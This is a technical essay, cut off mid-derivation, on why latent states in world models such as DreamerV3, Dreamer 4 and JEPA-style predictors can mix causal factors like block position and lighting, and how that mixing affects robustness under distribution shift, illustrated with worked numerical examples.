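# Entangled Latent States in Learned World Models and Their Cost Under Distribution Shift

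## What a latent world model learns and what entanglement means

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually given the actions of an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program. The motivation comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. This takes many attempts, which are slow and sometimes dangerous for a physical robot, and what the agent learns is tied to a single task. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes an alternative in which the agent first learns how the world responds to actions and then practices inside that model, so it doesn't have to relearn the dynamics for each new goal.

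Suppose a robot arm has to push a wooden block across a table to a marked square. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) uses a similar scene with two coloured blocks. Suppose also that a window and a lamp light the table, so the light changes from day to day. The robot can locate the block only through a camera. One small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, nearly all of them useless for deciding where to push.

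Most world models therefore compress what they have observed into a latent state, a vector or set of vectors far smaller than the image. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes the general form as two functions:

$$z_t = \phi(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t), \qquad p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The function $\phi$ turns the history of observations $o$ and actions $a$ into a latent state $z_t$, and $p_\theta$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back into $p_\theta$ with the next action produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states. The robot can use rollouts to compare hundreds of candidate pushes before it moves.

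Ideally the latent state would hold the positions of the block and gripper and the block's speed, but nobody specifies these variables by hand. The training objective determines what the state contains and how that information is spread across its numbers. The main families of world model use rather different objectives.

### The Dreamer objective

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, is the standard example of a model that learns its latent state by rebuilding images. Its state is a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, with two parts: a memory $h_t$, which a recurrent network updates at each step, and a code $z_t$, which the model samples from a probability distribution. Three equations define it, with $x_t$ for the current image:

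$$\text{recurrent state:}\quad h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{posterior:}\quad z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

$$\text{prior:}\quad \hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

In the block scene, $h_t$ combines the past with the push the robot has just made. The prior predicts the new code from $h_t$ alone, while the posterior also uses the new image. No images arrive during a rollout, so the model uses the prior.

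Three further networks read the pair $m_t = (h_t, z_t)$. A decoder rebuilds the image $x_t$, a second network predicts the reward $r_t$, and a third predicts a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues. The training loss sums three parts over time, with weights 1, 1 and 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\bigl[\,\log p(x_t \mid m_t) + \log p(r_t \mid m_t) + \log p(c_t \mid m_t)\,\bigr]$$

The other two parts compare the posterior distribution, here $Q_t$, with the prior, here $P_t$:

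$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(Q_t) \,\|\, P_t\,]\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,Q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(P_t)\,]\bigr)$$

The image term trains the state to encode whatever fills the image. A change in lighting alters almost every pixel on the table, while a small movement of the block alters only a patch, so this term can favor brightness over position. The reward term trains the state to encode anything that helps predict reward, here the gap between block and square. This term matters because, as Kim notes, a state can predict observations well and still lose distinctions that decide the reward. For example, whether the block lies just inside or just outside the square affects very few pixels. The continuation term trains the state to encode signs that the episode is about to end.

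The two KL terms train the model to forecast. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and "sg" marks the side of each term that receives no gradient from it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the prior to match the posterior. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, at a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that the prior can forecast. Below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both terms are constant and provide no gradient. Hafner and colleagues added this floor to avoid a degenerate solution in which the code is trivial to forecast because it holds too little information about the image.

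DreamerV3 trains its decoder to rebuild the current frame from a code that the encoder computed with that frame as input. The model predicts later codes from earlier ones, rather than predicting the next frame. The images still have the most influence on the representation. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the representation, and found that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal.

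If the lamp's brightness stays constant through an episode, the memory $h_t$ carries it after the first frame and the prior predicts it without error. Keeping it in the state then adds almost nothing to the KL term and improves the reconstructed image, so the loss favours a state that includes it. If the lamp flickers, each flicker adds to the KL term. The loss weights therefore control how much detail the state keeps. They do not determine what each number in the state represents, because every network reads the whole state and can learn to undo a mixture of position and brightness. The prior does predict the components of the code independently of one another given $h_t$, which favours statistically independent components, but this is a weaker property than each component representing one cause. Kori and Russo remark that Dreamer's learned states need not have any explicit causal meaning.

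### Dreamer 4: compress first, predict later

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train Dreamer 4 in stages. They first train a tokenizer, a network that compresses each video frame into a small set of latent vectors and rebuilds the frame from them. Its loss is the mean squared pixel error plus 0.2 times LPIPS, which measures how much two images differ in the features of a pretrained vision network. During training they hide a random share of each image's patches, from 0 to 90 per cent. This stage uses no actions or rewards.

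They then freeze the tokenizer and train a second network, the dynamics model, on its codes. Given the actions and a sequence of codes corrupted with noise, this network learns to restore the clean codes. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and refines it in four steps, conditioned on the previous frames. The dynamics model does learn to produce the next frame, but as codes rather than pixels. Hafner and colleagues add reward prediction only in a later phase, when they fine-tune the dynamics model with extra outputs for rewards and actions.

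The order of training affects entanglement. In DreamerV3, the forecasting and reward losses reach the encoder while it is still learning. In Dreamer 4, the tokenizer's codes are final before training uses any actions or rewards, so if the tokenizer spreads block position and lamp brightness over the same numbers, the dynamics model has to work with that arrangement. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that such a tokenizer has no explicit mechanism to separate what the agent controls from what it does not, or what affects reward from what does not. The dynamics model may still rearrange the information in its own hidden layers, so a test of "the latent state" of a Dreamer 4-style model has to specify whether it examines the tokenizer's codes or those hidden layers. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) covers an alternative, tokenizers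 that add a prediction objective to reconstruction.

The Dreamer 4 team built in one separation by hand. The part of the network that receives the task description gets information from the image codes but passes none back to them. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial for avoiding "causal confusion", since only actions, not the current task, should directly influence the predicted future.

### The JEPA objective

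A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, drops the decoder. It predicts the latent code of the next observation and never rebuilds pixels, in the hope that the code will keep the features that matter for the future and lose the rest. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a version with only two loss terms. An encoder maps each image to a code of 192 numbers, and a predictor takes that code and an action and outputs the next code:

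$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

Prediction alone would fail because the encoder produces both the input and the target. If it maps every image to the same vector, the prediction error is zero, but the code holds no information about the table. Researchers call this collapse. Dreamer's image term prevents it because no decoder can redraw the scene from a constant. A JEPA needs another way to prevent collapse, such as SIGReg, which pushes the codes $Z$ towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. SIGReg projects the codes onto 1,024 random directions and scores how far each one-dimensional projection departs from a Gaussian. It relies on a theorem that all the one-dimensional projections of a distribution together determine it. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes a model that replaces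 SIGReg with an inverse-dynamics loss, which requires a small network to infer the action taken between two consecutive codes. The network can't do this if the codes are constant.

Even without a pixel loss, nothing in the two terms guarantees that the state will leave out the lamp. A lamp that differs between recordings but stays steady within each is perfectly predictable, so keeping it adds little to the loss, and it supplies some of the spread that SIGReg requires. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) make the general point in *CF-JEPA* that models of this type treat controllable and uncontrollable information alike, so visual distractors can enter the representation. The Gaussian target is also unchanged by rotation, so it does not favor a code with position on one axis and brightness on another over a code that mixes the two.

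### Mixed factors and irrelevant content

A causal factor is a variable in the real or simulated world that could be changed on its own, such as the block's position, its mass, or the brightness of the lamp. An intervention directly sets one such variable, or an action, while everything else is held fixed. Pearl writes setting an action to $a$ as $do(a)$. Recorded data may not show what an intervention would do. Suppose the person steering the robot could feel the block's weight through the controls and pushed harder when it was heavy, but heavy and light blocks looked the same on camera. The recordings would then pair hard pushes with short movements, and a model fitted to them would underestimate how far a hard push moves a light block. Kori and Russo state that an action-conditioned prediction can count as the effect of $do(a)$ when the actions were random, or when no unmeasured cause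 influenced both action and outcome.

A latent state is entangled when its parts each depend on several causal factors, and disentangled, or factored, when different parts carry different factors or groups of factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, formally define two sets of variables as completely entangled when every variable in one changes with every variable in the other, so that all the partial derivatives between them are non-zero almost everywhere. They add that no single formal notion of disentanglement is widely accepted. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) separates three properties often grouped under that word. Modularity means that each part of the state captures at most one factor, compactness means that a single part captures each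 factor, and explicitness means that the state retains all the task-relevant information about the factors. Here, entanglement means a failure of modularity, so a state that spreads the block's position over ten numbers that carry nothing else is disentangled, though not compact.

Irrelevant content is a different matter. It is information in the latent state that affects neither the task nor the outcome of the agent's actions, and it can be present whether or not factors are mixed. Write $x$ for the block's position along the table, $g$ for the gripper's position and $\ell$ for the brightness of the lamp. Four possible latent states show that the two faults are independent:

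| Latent state | Mixes factors | Holds irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|
| $(x,\ g)$ | no | no |
| $(x,\ g,\ \ell)$ | no | yes |
| $(x+g,\ x-g)$ | yes | no |
| $(x+\ell,\ x-\ell,\ g)$ | yes | yes |

If we leave $g$ out of the state in the last row, a push that moves the block by $a$ adds $a$ to both remaining numbers. The next state is therefore perfectly predictable, and half the sum of the two numbers gives the exact position, so mixing has lost no information. Suppose a control policy then learns from recordings made at noon, when $\ell$ was always 0.5. In those recordings, "half the sum" and "the first number minus 0.5" both give the position, so the policy could learn either rule. On a dark afternoon with $\ell = 0.1$, the first rule is still exact, but the second is wrong by 0.4. The mixture makes this error possible, but it occurs only if the policy has learned the second rule.

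The irrelevant content does harm in a different way, through the distance used for planning. LeWorldModel chooses the actions whose predicted final code is closest, in squared distance, to the code of a goal image. In the separated state $(x, \ell)$, that distance is $(x - x_{\text{goal}})^2 + (\ell - \ell_{\text{goal}})^2$. In the mixed state it is exactly twice that, so this simple kind of mixing doesn't change which plan is chosen. The light term is also harmless while the predictor is accurate, because no push changes the light and the term adds the same amount to every plan's distance. It can change how the plans rank when the predictor errs under unfamiliar light and its errors vary from plan to plan. Separating $\ell$ helps here only if the planner ignores that part of the state.

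The two faults also need different fixes. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, distinguish learning invariant features, which discards information, from disentangling, which keeps the information and separates its factors. They prefer disentangling because it is often hard to know in advance which factors will matter. For example, a robot doesn't need to represent brightness to push a block to a square, but it does if it is later asked to push the block into the shade.

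### Four ways conditions can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The state $s_t$ contains all the causal factors at time $t$, including the lamp. The training data depend on how often each combination of factors occurs, $p(s_t)$, which actions were recorded in each state, $p(a_t \mid s_t)$, and how the world responds, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Shifts differ in which of these three distributions they change.

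An appearance shift changes factors that affect the image but not the motion, such as the color of a lamp or a block, to values outside the training range. A changed correlation combines familiar values in a new way. Suppose the robot's training recordings always began with the block on the left in bright morning light and on the right in dim evening light. A model could learn to treat brightness as evidence of position, which could mislead it when the block is on the right in bright light. Both shifts alter $p(s_t)$.

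A change in physics changes how objects respond to the same action. If someone waxes the table, the images look the same but the block slides twice as far. The model has to learn the new friction however its latent state is arranged, though a factored state might limit how much it has to relearn. A shift that looks visual can change the physics. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) points out that changing an object's shape also changes how it behaves on contact.

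The remaining shift is toward actions that are rare in the training data. If an expert always pushed the block squarely from behind, the model has little evidence about pushing on a corner, which spins the block, but a planner searching for good actions may well try it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) frames the issue as whether the data contain the state-action pairs that future decisions will rely on, and stresses that more varied images or a larger dataset do not by themselves solve this problem.

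Published tests often combine changes in appearance and physics. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for such experiments, tests models on expert recordings, then on random behaviour, and then on random behaviour with colour, shape, size and background all varied. A drop in performance at the last step could come from appearance, physics or both, so the platform also lets researchers vary specific visual factors.

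### The claims under test

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) states the common view that predictive latent states are often entangled and only weakly aligned with the underlying causal factors, and that this limits robustness out of distribution. This view and the remedy it suggests involve four claims that need different evidence.

1. The training objective permits mixing: a state that blends position and brightness can score as well as one that separates them.
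2. Trained models do in fact mix causal factors.
3. Mixing causes failures when conditions change.
4. Latent states that keep factors apart reduce those failures.

A proof can settle whether a stated objective allows a latent world model to mix factors, but a proof that mixing is possible doesn't establish how much of it ordinary training produces. That has to be measured inside trained models. It is harder to show that mixing causes failures under distribution shift. A model that fails under a new lamp may have mixed its factors, stored irrelevant content separately, or never been trained on that kind of light, and all three can produce the same observable failure. To attribute the failure to mixing, an experiment has to change the mixing and little else.

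The fourth claim can be true even if the third is false. A method that splits the latent state usually adds a new loss, more training and a planner that reads only part of the state, and any of these could account for an improvement. Jha and colleagues control for the extra training by fine-tuning a copy of the same pretrained dynamics model, without the split, for the same number of steps on the same data.

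## Theory: why predicting the next frame does not separate causes

A few lines of algebra show that a training objective can permit mixing, which is the first of the four claims. Prediction has two other weaknesses that are often discussed with this one. A pixel loss gives little weight to small objects, and a predictor relies on anything that correlates with the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. Either weakness can make a world model fail in new conditions, even if its latent state is not mixed.

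### Relabelling the latent state

Take a world model that fits its data perfectly. It has a latent state $z$, a dynamics function $f$ that turns $z$ and an action $a$ into the next state, and a decoder $g$ that turns a state into an image. Choose any invertible map $m$, meaning one that a second map can undo exactly, and build another model from it:

$$\tilde z = m(z), \qquad \tilde f(\tilde z, a) = m\bigl(f(m^{-1}(\tilde z), a)\bigr), \qquad \tilde g(\tilde z) = g\bigl(m^{-1}(\tilde z)\bigr).$$

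In short notation the new dynamics are $m \circ f \circ m^{-1}$ and the new decoder is $g \circ m^{-1}$, where the function on the right acts first. The new model's prediction of the next image is

$$\tilde g\bigl(\tilde f(\tilde z, a)\bigr) = g\Bigl(m^{-1}\bigl(m(f(m^{-1}(m(z)), a))\bigr)\Bigr) = g\bigl(f(z,a)\bigr).$$

Each $m$ cancels with its inverse, so the two models predict the same image after every action from every state, inside and outside the training data. Prediction error therefore cannot distinguish them, however thoroughly $m$ scrambles the state.

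In the block scene, let $z$ consist of the block's position $x$ and the lamp's brightness $\ell$. A push of size $a$ adds $a$ to $x$ and leaves $\ell$ alone. Now rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{x+\ell}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x-\ell}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This is the earlier mixture $(x+\ell,\ x-\ell)$ on a different scale. A push adds $a/\sqrt2$ to both numbers, and the decoder can still draw the correct picture. With a starting position of 3 and a starting brightness of 1, the coordinates behave like this:

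| | $x$ | $\ell$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| After a push of 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.54 | 2.12 |
| After the lamp brightens by 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.54 | 0.71 |

When only the lamp changes, both coordinates move. A push and a brighter lamp each raise $u$ from 2.83 to 3.54, so $u$ alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSReg* that such a state predicts the scene as well as a separated one, but a controller that may change only one latent number can't move the object without also changing the lighting. They also describe a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left and keep a nearby knife still. If one latent number mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can shift the knife.

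The other terms of the training loss do not reliably favor latents that separate causes over latents that mix them. In the JEPA loss, rotating the latents changes neither the Gaussian target nor the squared prediction error. In DreamerV3, the KL divergence between posterior and prior does not change when one invertible map relabels both distributions. Some relabellings still raise the loss, because the prior predicts the components of the code independently given the memory and can't match a distribution in which relabelling has made them dependent. This restriction does not apply to the memory itself.

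*Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) examines which relabellings of the state remain possible when the dynamics are not free to change and each image fully determines the state. If the modeller knows the dynamics exactly, the remaining relabellings are those that commute with the dynamics, meaning that relabelling before a step gives the same result as relabelling after it. A change of units is a familiar example, since Newton's laws work equally well in metres and inches.

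Applied to the block, their result excludes some mixed states but not all. If a push must add $a$ to the first coordinate and nothing to the second, the 45-degree rotation is ruled out. The state $(x+\ell,\ \ell)$ is still allowed, though its first coordinate mixes position with brightness. The rule also allows any state of the form $(x + p(\ell),\ q(\ell))$ with $q$ invertible, so even perfect knowledge of how pushes work does not remove all the mixing.

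World models rarely have that knowledge, because they learn the dynamics together with the state or after it. Ahuja and colleagues call a dynamics function an imitator if it reproduces another one through a relabelling of the latent state. For example, a function that multiplies numbers can imitate one that adds them if the latent state stores their exponentials. They note that imitators are easy to construct when the candidate functions include a flexible class such as multi-layer perceptrons (standard fully connected neural networks).

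### Independent components can still be mixtures

Requiring the components of the state to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about another, excludes mixtures only under certain conditions. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this requirement to recover hidden sources, such as separate voices from several microphones that each pick up all of them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when it works. If every measurement is a weighted sum of the sources and the sources are not Gaussian, independence is enough to find them, apart from their order, sign and scale. ICA fails for Gaussian sources because the joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from its centre, so rotating them produces mixtures that are also independent.

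An image depends nonlinearly on causes such as position and brightness. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that infinitely many solutions always exist for nonlinear mixing if nothing limits the mixing function. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti trace this to a 1952 construction by Darmois. Its first component can be any mixture, and its second is a number between 0 and 1 that ranks the remaining possibilities for each value of the first. This rank is spread evenly over its range whatever the first component's value, so the two are independent.

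The construction is easy to carry out for the block. Let position and brightness vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and take their sum as the mixture. When the sum is at most 1, the position is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and the sum, so its rank is the position divided by the sum. Replacing the sum by its own rank gives

$$p = \frac{(x+\ell)^2}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{x}{x+\ell} \qquad (x + \ell \le 1),$$

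with similar formulas when the sum exceeds 1. Like the original pair, $p$ and $q$ are independent, and each spreads evenly between 0 and 1. Yet if the block stays at 0.4 while the light rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the pair moves from (0.125, 0.8) to (0.32, 0.5). Neither a test of independence nor a comparison with a target distribution can tell this state from the true one.

Locatello and colleagues prove that, for any latent distribution with a density and at least two independent components, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged but completely entangle the new components with the old ones. A learner that sees only images cannot tell the original variables from the scrambled ones. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one set, it is entangled with respect to the other.

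They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement. Random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team could not identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors. This is roughly what one would expect if the objective does not determine which representation a model learns. However, the methods they tested learn from still images and are not world models.

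The theorem rules out a guarantee of separation for arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues state explicitly that separation remains possible on particular data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for the structure that real scenes may have, and that some models may naturally converge to a separated solution. Under the theorem, anyone who expects separation must rely on an inductive bias, a preference built into the model or the data that favours some solutions over others.

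The order of frames could provide such a preference. Darmois's construction treats each observation as an independent draw, whereas a world model sees frames in sequence. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that if two sources are independent, the present value of one is also independent of past values of the other at every time lag, and each lag rules out some mixtures. This helps only if the training objective enforces those constraints, and Dreamer's does not, because the forecast of each component can depend on the whole memory. Under further conditions on the data and dynamics, prediction can recover the underlying state up to a rotation, but that does not rule out the 45-degree mixture.

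### Small objects contribute little to a pixel loss

A frame of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 pixels. A ball that covers 40 of them accounts for about 1% of the terms in the squared reconstruction error, even if the whole task is to catch it. The error signal from such a small object is so weak that the encoder often fails to learn to represent it. Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, call this problem object vanishing and observed it in the original Dreamer, which was trained on images of this size.

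Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in one colour channel, and the ball covers 40 pixels that each differ from the table by 0.5. A reconstruction that leaves the ball out has a squared error of $40 \times 0.25 = 10$. One that draws the ball in the wrong place, with no overlap, has an error of 20, because the pixels are wrong both where the ball is and where it was drawn. If the model's best guess of the ball's position has less than a 50% chance of being right, leaving the ball out therefore gives a lower expected error.

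If the lamp brightens the whole frame by 0.05, ignoring the change adds $4{,}096 \times 0.0025 \approx 10$ to the loss, as much as ignoring the ball. At 0.1, a fifth of the ball's contrast, it adds about 41. One number in the latent state can remove this error, whereas the ball needs two coordinates, so minimising the loss favours encoding the lamp when the state has limited room. With enough capacity and training the model could encode both, so the pixel-area argument predicts a problem only where capacity or training time is short.

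Video backgrounds make the competition harder. *MuDreamer* (2024) replaced the plain backgrounds of simulated control tasks with unrelated videos of people driving cars. DreamerV3's reconstructions then reproduced details of the background but lost the simulated robot's body. Even with plain backgrounds, the ball in the Cup Catch task could vanish. MuDreamer trains without a reconstruction loss, and when a decoder was used to inspect what it had learned, the reconstructions kept the body and showed the background as a blur or a single colour. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) starts from the same diagnosis and replaces reconstruction with an objective that links states and actions to local patches of future frames.

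Removing the decoder does not always protect small objects, however. *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called DMC-Subtle, notes that many decoder-free methods depend on data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Randomly shifting an image can push a small object out of the frame, and altering its colours is harmful when the task depends on colour. Hafner and colleagues' tests of DreamerV3 also showed that reconstruction is useful.

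All of this concerns irrelevant content and the relevant content that it displaces. A perfectly disentangled state can have the same fault.

### A nuisance that predicts well

A nuisance is a variable that changes the observation or co-varies with the outcome but does not cause the outcome. In the recordings described earlier, the block sat on the left in bright morning light and on the right in dim evening light. Let $s$ be the block's position, increasing to the right, and $c$ the darkness of the room, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The latent state encodes $c$ exactly but $s$ only as a noisy reading $\hat s = s + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.25 and is independent of everything else. A linear predictor estimates $s$ as $w_1 \hat s + w_2 c$.

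Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared error on the training data. They solve

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix holds the variances and covariance of the two inputs, and the right-hand side holds their covariances with the true position. The solution is

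$$w_1 = \frac{1 - 0.95^2}{1.25 - 0.95^2} = \frac{0.0975}{0.3475} \approx 0.28, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.95 \times 0.25}{0.3475} \approx 0.68.$$

The predictor gives more than twice as much weight to the room's darkness as to the reading of the block itself. On the training data this is the right thing to do. To see what happens when the correlation changes to some other value $r$ while the weights stay fixed, write out the expected squared error:

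$$E(r) = (1-w_1)^2 + 0.25\,w_1^2 + w_2^2 - 2(1-w_1)\,w_2\,r \approx 1.004 - 0.983\,r.$$

A predictor that ignores darkness uses the weight $1/1.25 = 0.8$ on the noisy reading, and its error is 0.20 whatever the correlation.

| Correlation between position and darkness | Error using both inputs | Error ignoring darkness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (training) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| −0.95 (reversed) | 1.94 | 0.20 |

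Always guessing the average position would give an error of 1. The full predictor does no better than that when the correlation is gone, and its error is nearly twice as large when the correlation is reversed. The full predictor keeps its advantage only while the correlation stays above about 0.82. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the weights above are already what unlimited data would give.

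The nuisance gets weight because the state's reading of position is noisy. If the state carried position exactly, the solution would be $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and the reversed correlation would do no harm. If the noise variance rose to 1, the solution would be $w_1 = 0.09$ and $w_2 = 0.87$. The pixel-area problem can therefore make this one worse. When an encoder records a small object badly, the state contains a noisy reading of the true cause and a clean reading of the lighting, so least squares shifts the weight to the lighting.

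The predictor in this example fails because it attributes an effect to the wrong cause, even though the state is disentangled, with position and darkness stored as separate numbers. The Do-JEPA experiments, described later, test trained models on a false correlation planted in the data.

### Actions that the recordings do not contain

Gaps in the recorded actions also lead a model to attribute effects to the wrong causes. Kim states the general result as a proposition that a state sufficient for predicting observed transitions does not determine what would happen under other actions, unless the modeller adds assumptions or interventions. The simplest case is a predictor that never receives the actions. If half the recorded pushes went left and half went right, its best estimate of the average outcome is that the block stays put, which is wrong for every push.

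Giving the predictor the actions helps only if they vary. Let $d$ be the block's distance from the square, with the true rule $d' = d + a$, where $d'$ is the distance after the push. The person steering the robot always pushed the block half the remaining way, so $a = -d/2$ in every recording. Three rules then fit the recordings exactly:

- $d' = d + a$, the truth.
- $d' = d/2$, in which pushes do nothing and the block creeps home by itself.
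- $d' = -a$, in which the next distance depends on the push alone.

If the robot pushes a block at distance 2 the full way, with $a = -2$, the rules predict remaining distances of 0, 1 and 2, respectively. A planner using the last rule would predict that the push has no effect.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study linear Gaussian dynamics. Suppose the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the recorded actions, adds random variation with variance $\sigma^2$ to an otherwise fixed response to the state. They prove that if $\sigma$ is above zero and their other conditions hold, the best possible predictor correctly predicts the effect of every action. Training in practice doesn't reach that predictor, so the size of $\sigma$ matters. They construct a predictor whose extra error on the recorded behaviour is $\delta$, but whose error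 is $\delta/\sigma^2$ when the actions vary with variance 1, a hundredfold increase if $\sigma = 0.1$. They chose the action direction with the least variety for this construction, so it shows an amplification that can occur, and a typical trained predictor may do better.

They also trained models while varying only $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$ the predictions were accurate for the recorded behaviour but badly wrong for other actions. As $\sigma$ rose, those errors shrank, and the error of a planner that used the model fell sharply. The learned state stayed close to a rotated copy of the true one throughout, so the quality of the state can't explain the difference.

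### When mixing leads to failure

Of these arguments, only relabelling concerns mixing, and it does not by itself imply any failure. The relabelled model makes the same predictions as the original everywhere, including under a new lamp. Any harm must come from what a network learns from limited data, as it could for the policy trained only on noon recordings.

Exactly linear dynamics leave no opening for it. If $z' = Az + Ba$ and a rotation $Q$ mixes the state, the new dynamics are

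$$\tilde z' = QAQ^{\top}\tilde z + QBa,$$

which is linear again. A linear model has only these coefficients to learn, and once varied training data have fixed them, they hold at any brightness. Planning by squared distance to a goal is also unaffected, as the earlier calculation showed, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) notes that the same holds for any cost that rotations leave unchanged.

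A neural network has far more freedom, because its training data constrain it only where there are data. The curved mixture $(p, q)$ from Darmois's construction shows how mixing can then cause failure. Suppose a tokenizer, trained in the manner of Dreamer 4's first stage, learned this code from video under every kind of light, and a dynamics network then learned from robot recordings made only in dim light, at $\ell = 0.1$. With the block at 0.4, a push of 0.1 increases $p$ by 0.055, from 0.125 to 0.18, and $q$ by 0.033, from 0.8 to 0.833.

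The robot now works in brighter light, at $\ell = 0.4$, with the block again at 0.4 and the code at (0.32, 0.5). If the network applies the increase it learned for this push at this position, it predicts (0.375, 0.533). That code decodes to a position of 0.46, but the block moves to 0.50. The network underestimates the movement by nearly 40%, although its predictions in dim light were perfect and nothing about pushing has changed. Another network might extrapolate differently and do better or worse, since the recordings it learned from contain no bright states.

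With the same extrapolation rule, a separated state avoids the error because a push adds 0.1 to position at every brightness. The 45-degree rotation also avoids it, because a push always adds 0.07 to each coordinate. The error in the example comes from a mixture that makes the effect of a push depend on brightness, combined with recordings that don't include the brightness where the error occurs.

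Real dynamics are not linear, since blocks hit walls and tip over, but a plain rotation of the state need not hurt a fully connected network. Rotating the network's inputs is equivalent to rotating the weights of its first layer. If those weights start as independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, the rotated starting point is as likely as the original. Under plain gradient descent, the expected error is then the same for the mixed and the separated state, in both familiar and new light. This equivalence breaks with optimisers that scale each weight separately, such as Adam, and with any design in which part of the system reads only some of the coordinates.

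Separation has a clearer benefit in designs of that kind. If darkness has its own coordinate, a designer who knows it is a nuisance can disconnect it from the predictor and accept an error of 0.20 in all conditions. If the noisy reading and the darkness are rotated by 45 degrees, a linear predictor that reads both new coordinates still has errors of 0.07 in training and 1.94 after the reversal. But disconnecting one coordinate no longer removes the nuisance, because each contains half of it. A predictor that reads only $(\hat s + c)/\sqrt2$ has an error of 0.08 in training and 1.03 after the reversal. Here, mixing removed the simplest way to get rid of the false correlation, although it did not create that correlation.

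Zheng and colleagues measured how much mixing hurts the performance of modules that can use only a few latent coordinates. They mixed the true variables with random rotations, used their method to undo the rotation, and compared the mixed and separated states on six tests of such modules. Three tests involved editing images in different environments, and the others covered control learned from few examples, short-horizon prediction, and detection of surprising transitions. The separated state did better on all six, in nearly every run, while readouts that could use every coordinate performed equally well on both. The benchmarks were simulated, and the comparison varied how much of the state a module could use rather than the conditions it worked in.

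## Theory: when prediction does recover the underlying state

The relabelling argument compares two models by the images they predict, which are the same. A JEPA computes its loss between latent codes, so relabelling the codes can change the loss even when it would change no image. Two theorems from 2026 use this difference to show that, under strong assumptions about the world and the data, every curved relabelling of the true variables raises a JEPA's loss, and only rotations and reflections reach the minimum. The objective then still allows factors to be mixed, but only by adding and subtracting them.

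### Why a curved code costs more

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proves one of these theorems. LeJEPA, the forerunner of LeWorldModel, has the SIGReg term but no predictor or actions. It trains on pairs of related images, such as two frames of a video, and pulls their codes together.

The theorem assumes that a few hidden variables, say the block's position $x$ and the lamp's brightness $\ell$, are independent and follow standard Gaussian distributions. Between the two views every variable changes by the same rule,

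$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one view and the next. The image may depend on the variables in any nonlinear way, as long as it determines them. Write $h(z)$ for the code that the encoder assigns to a scene with true variables $z$. LeJEPA then solves

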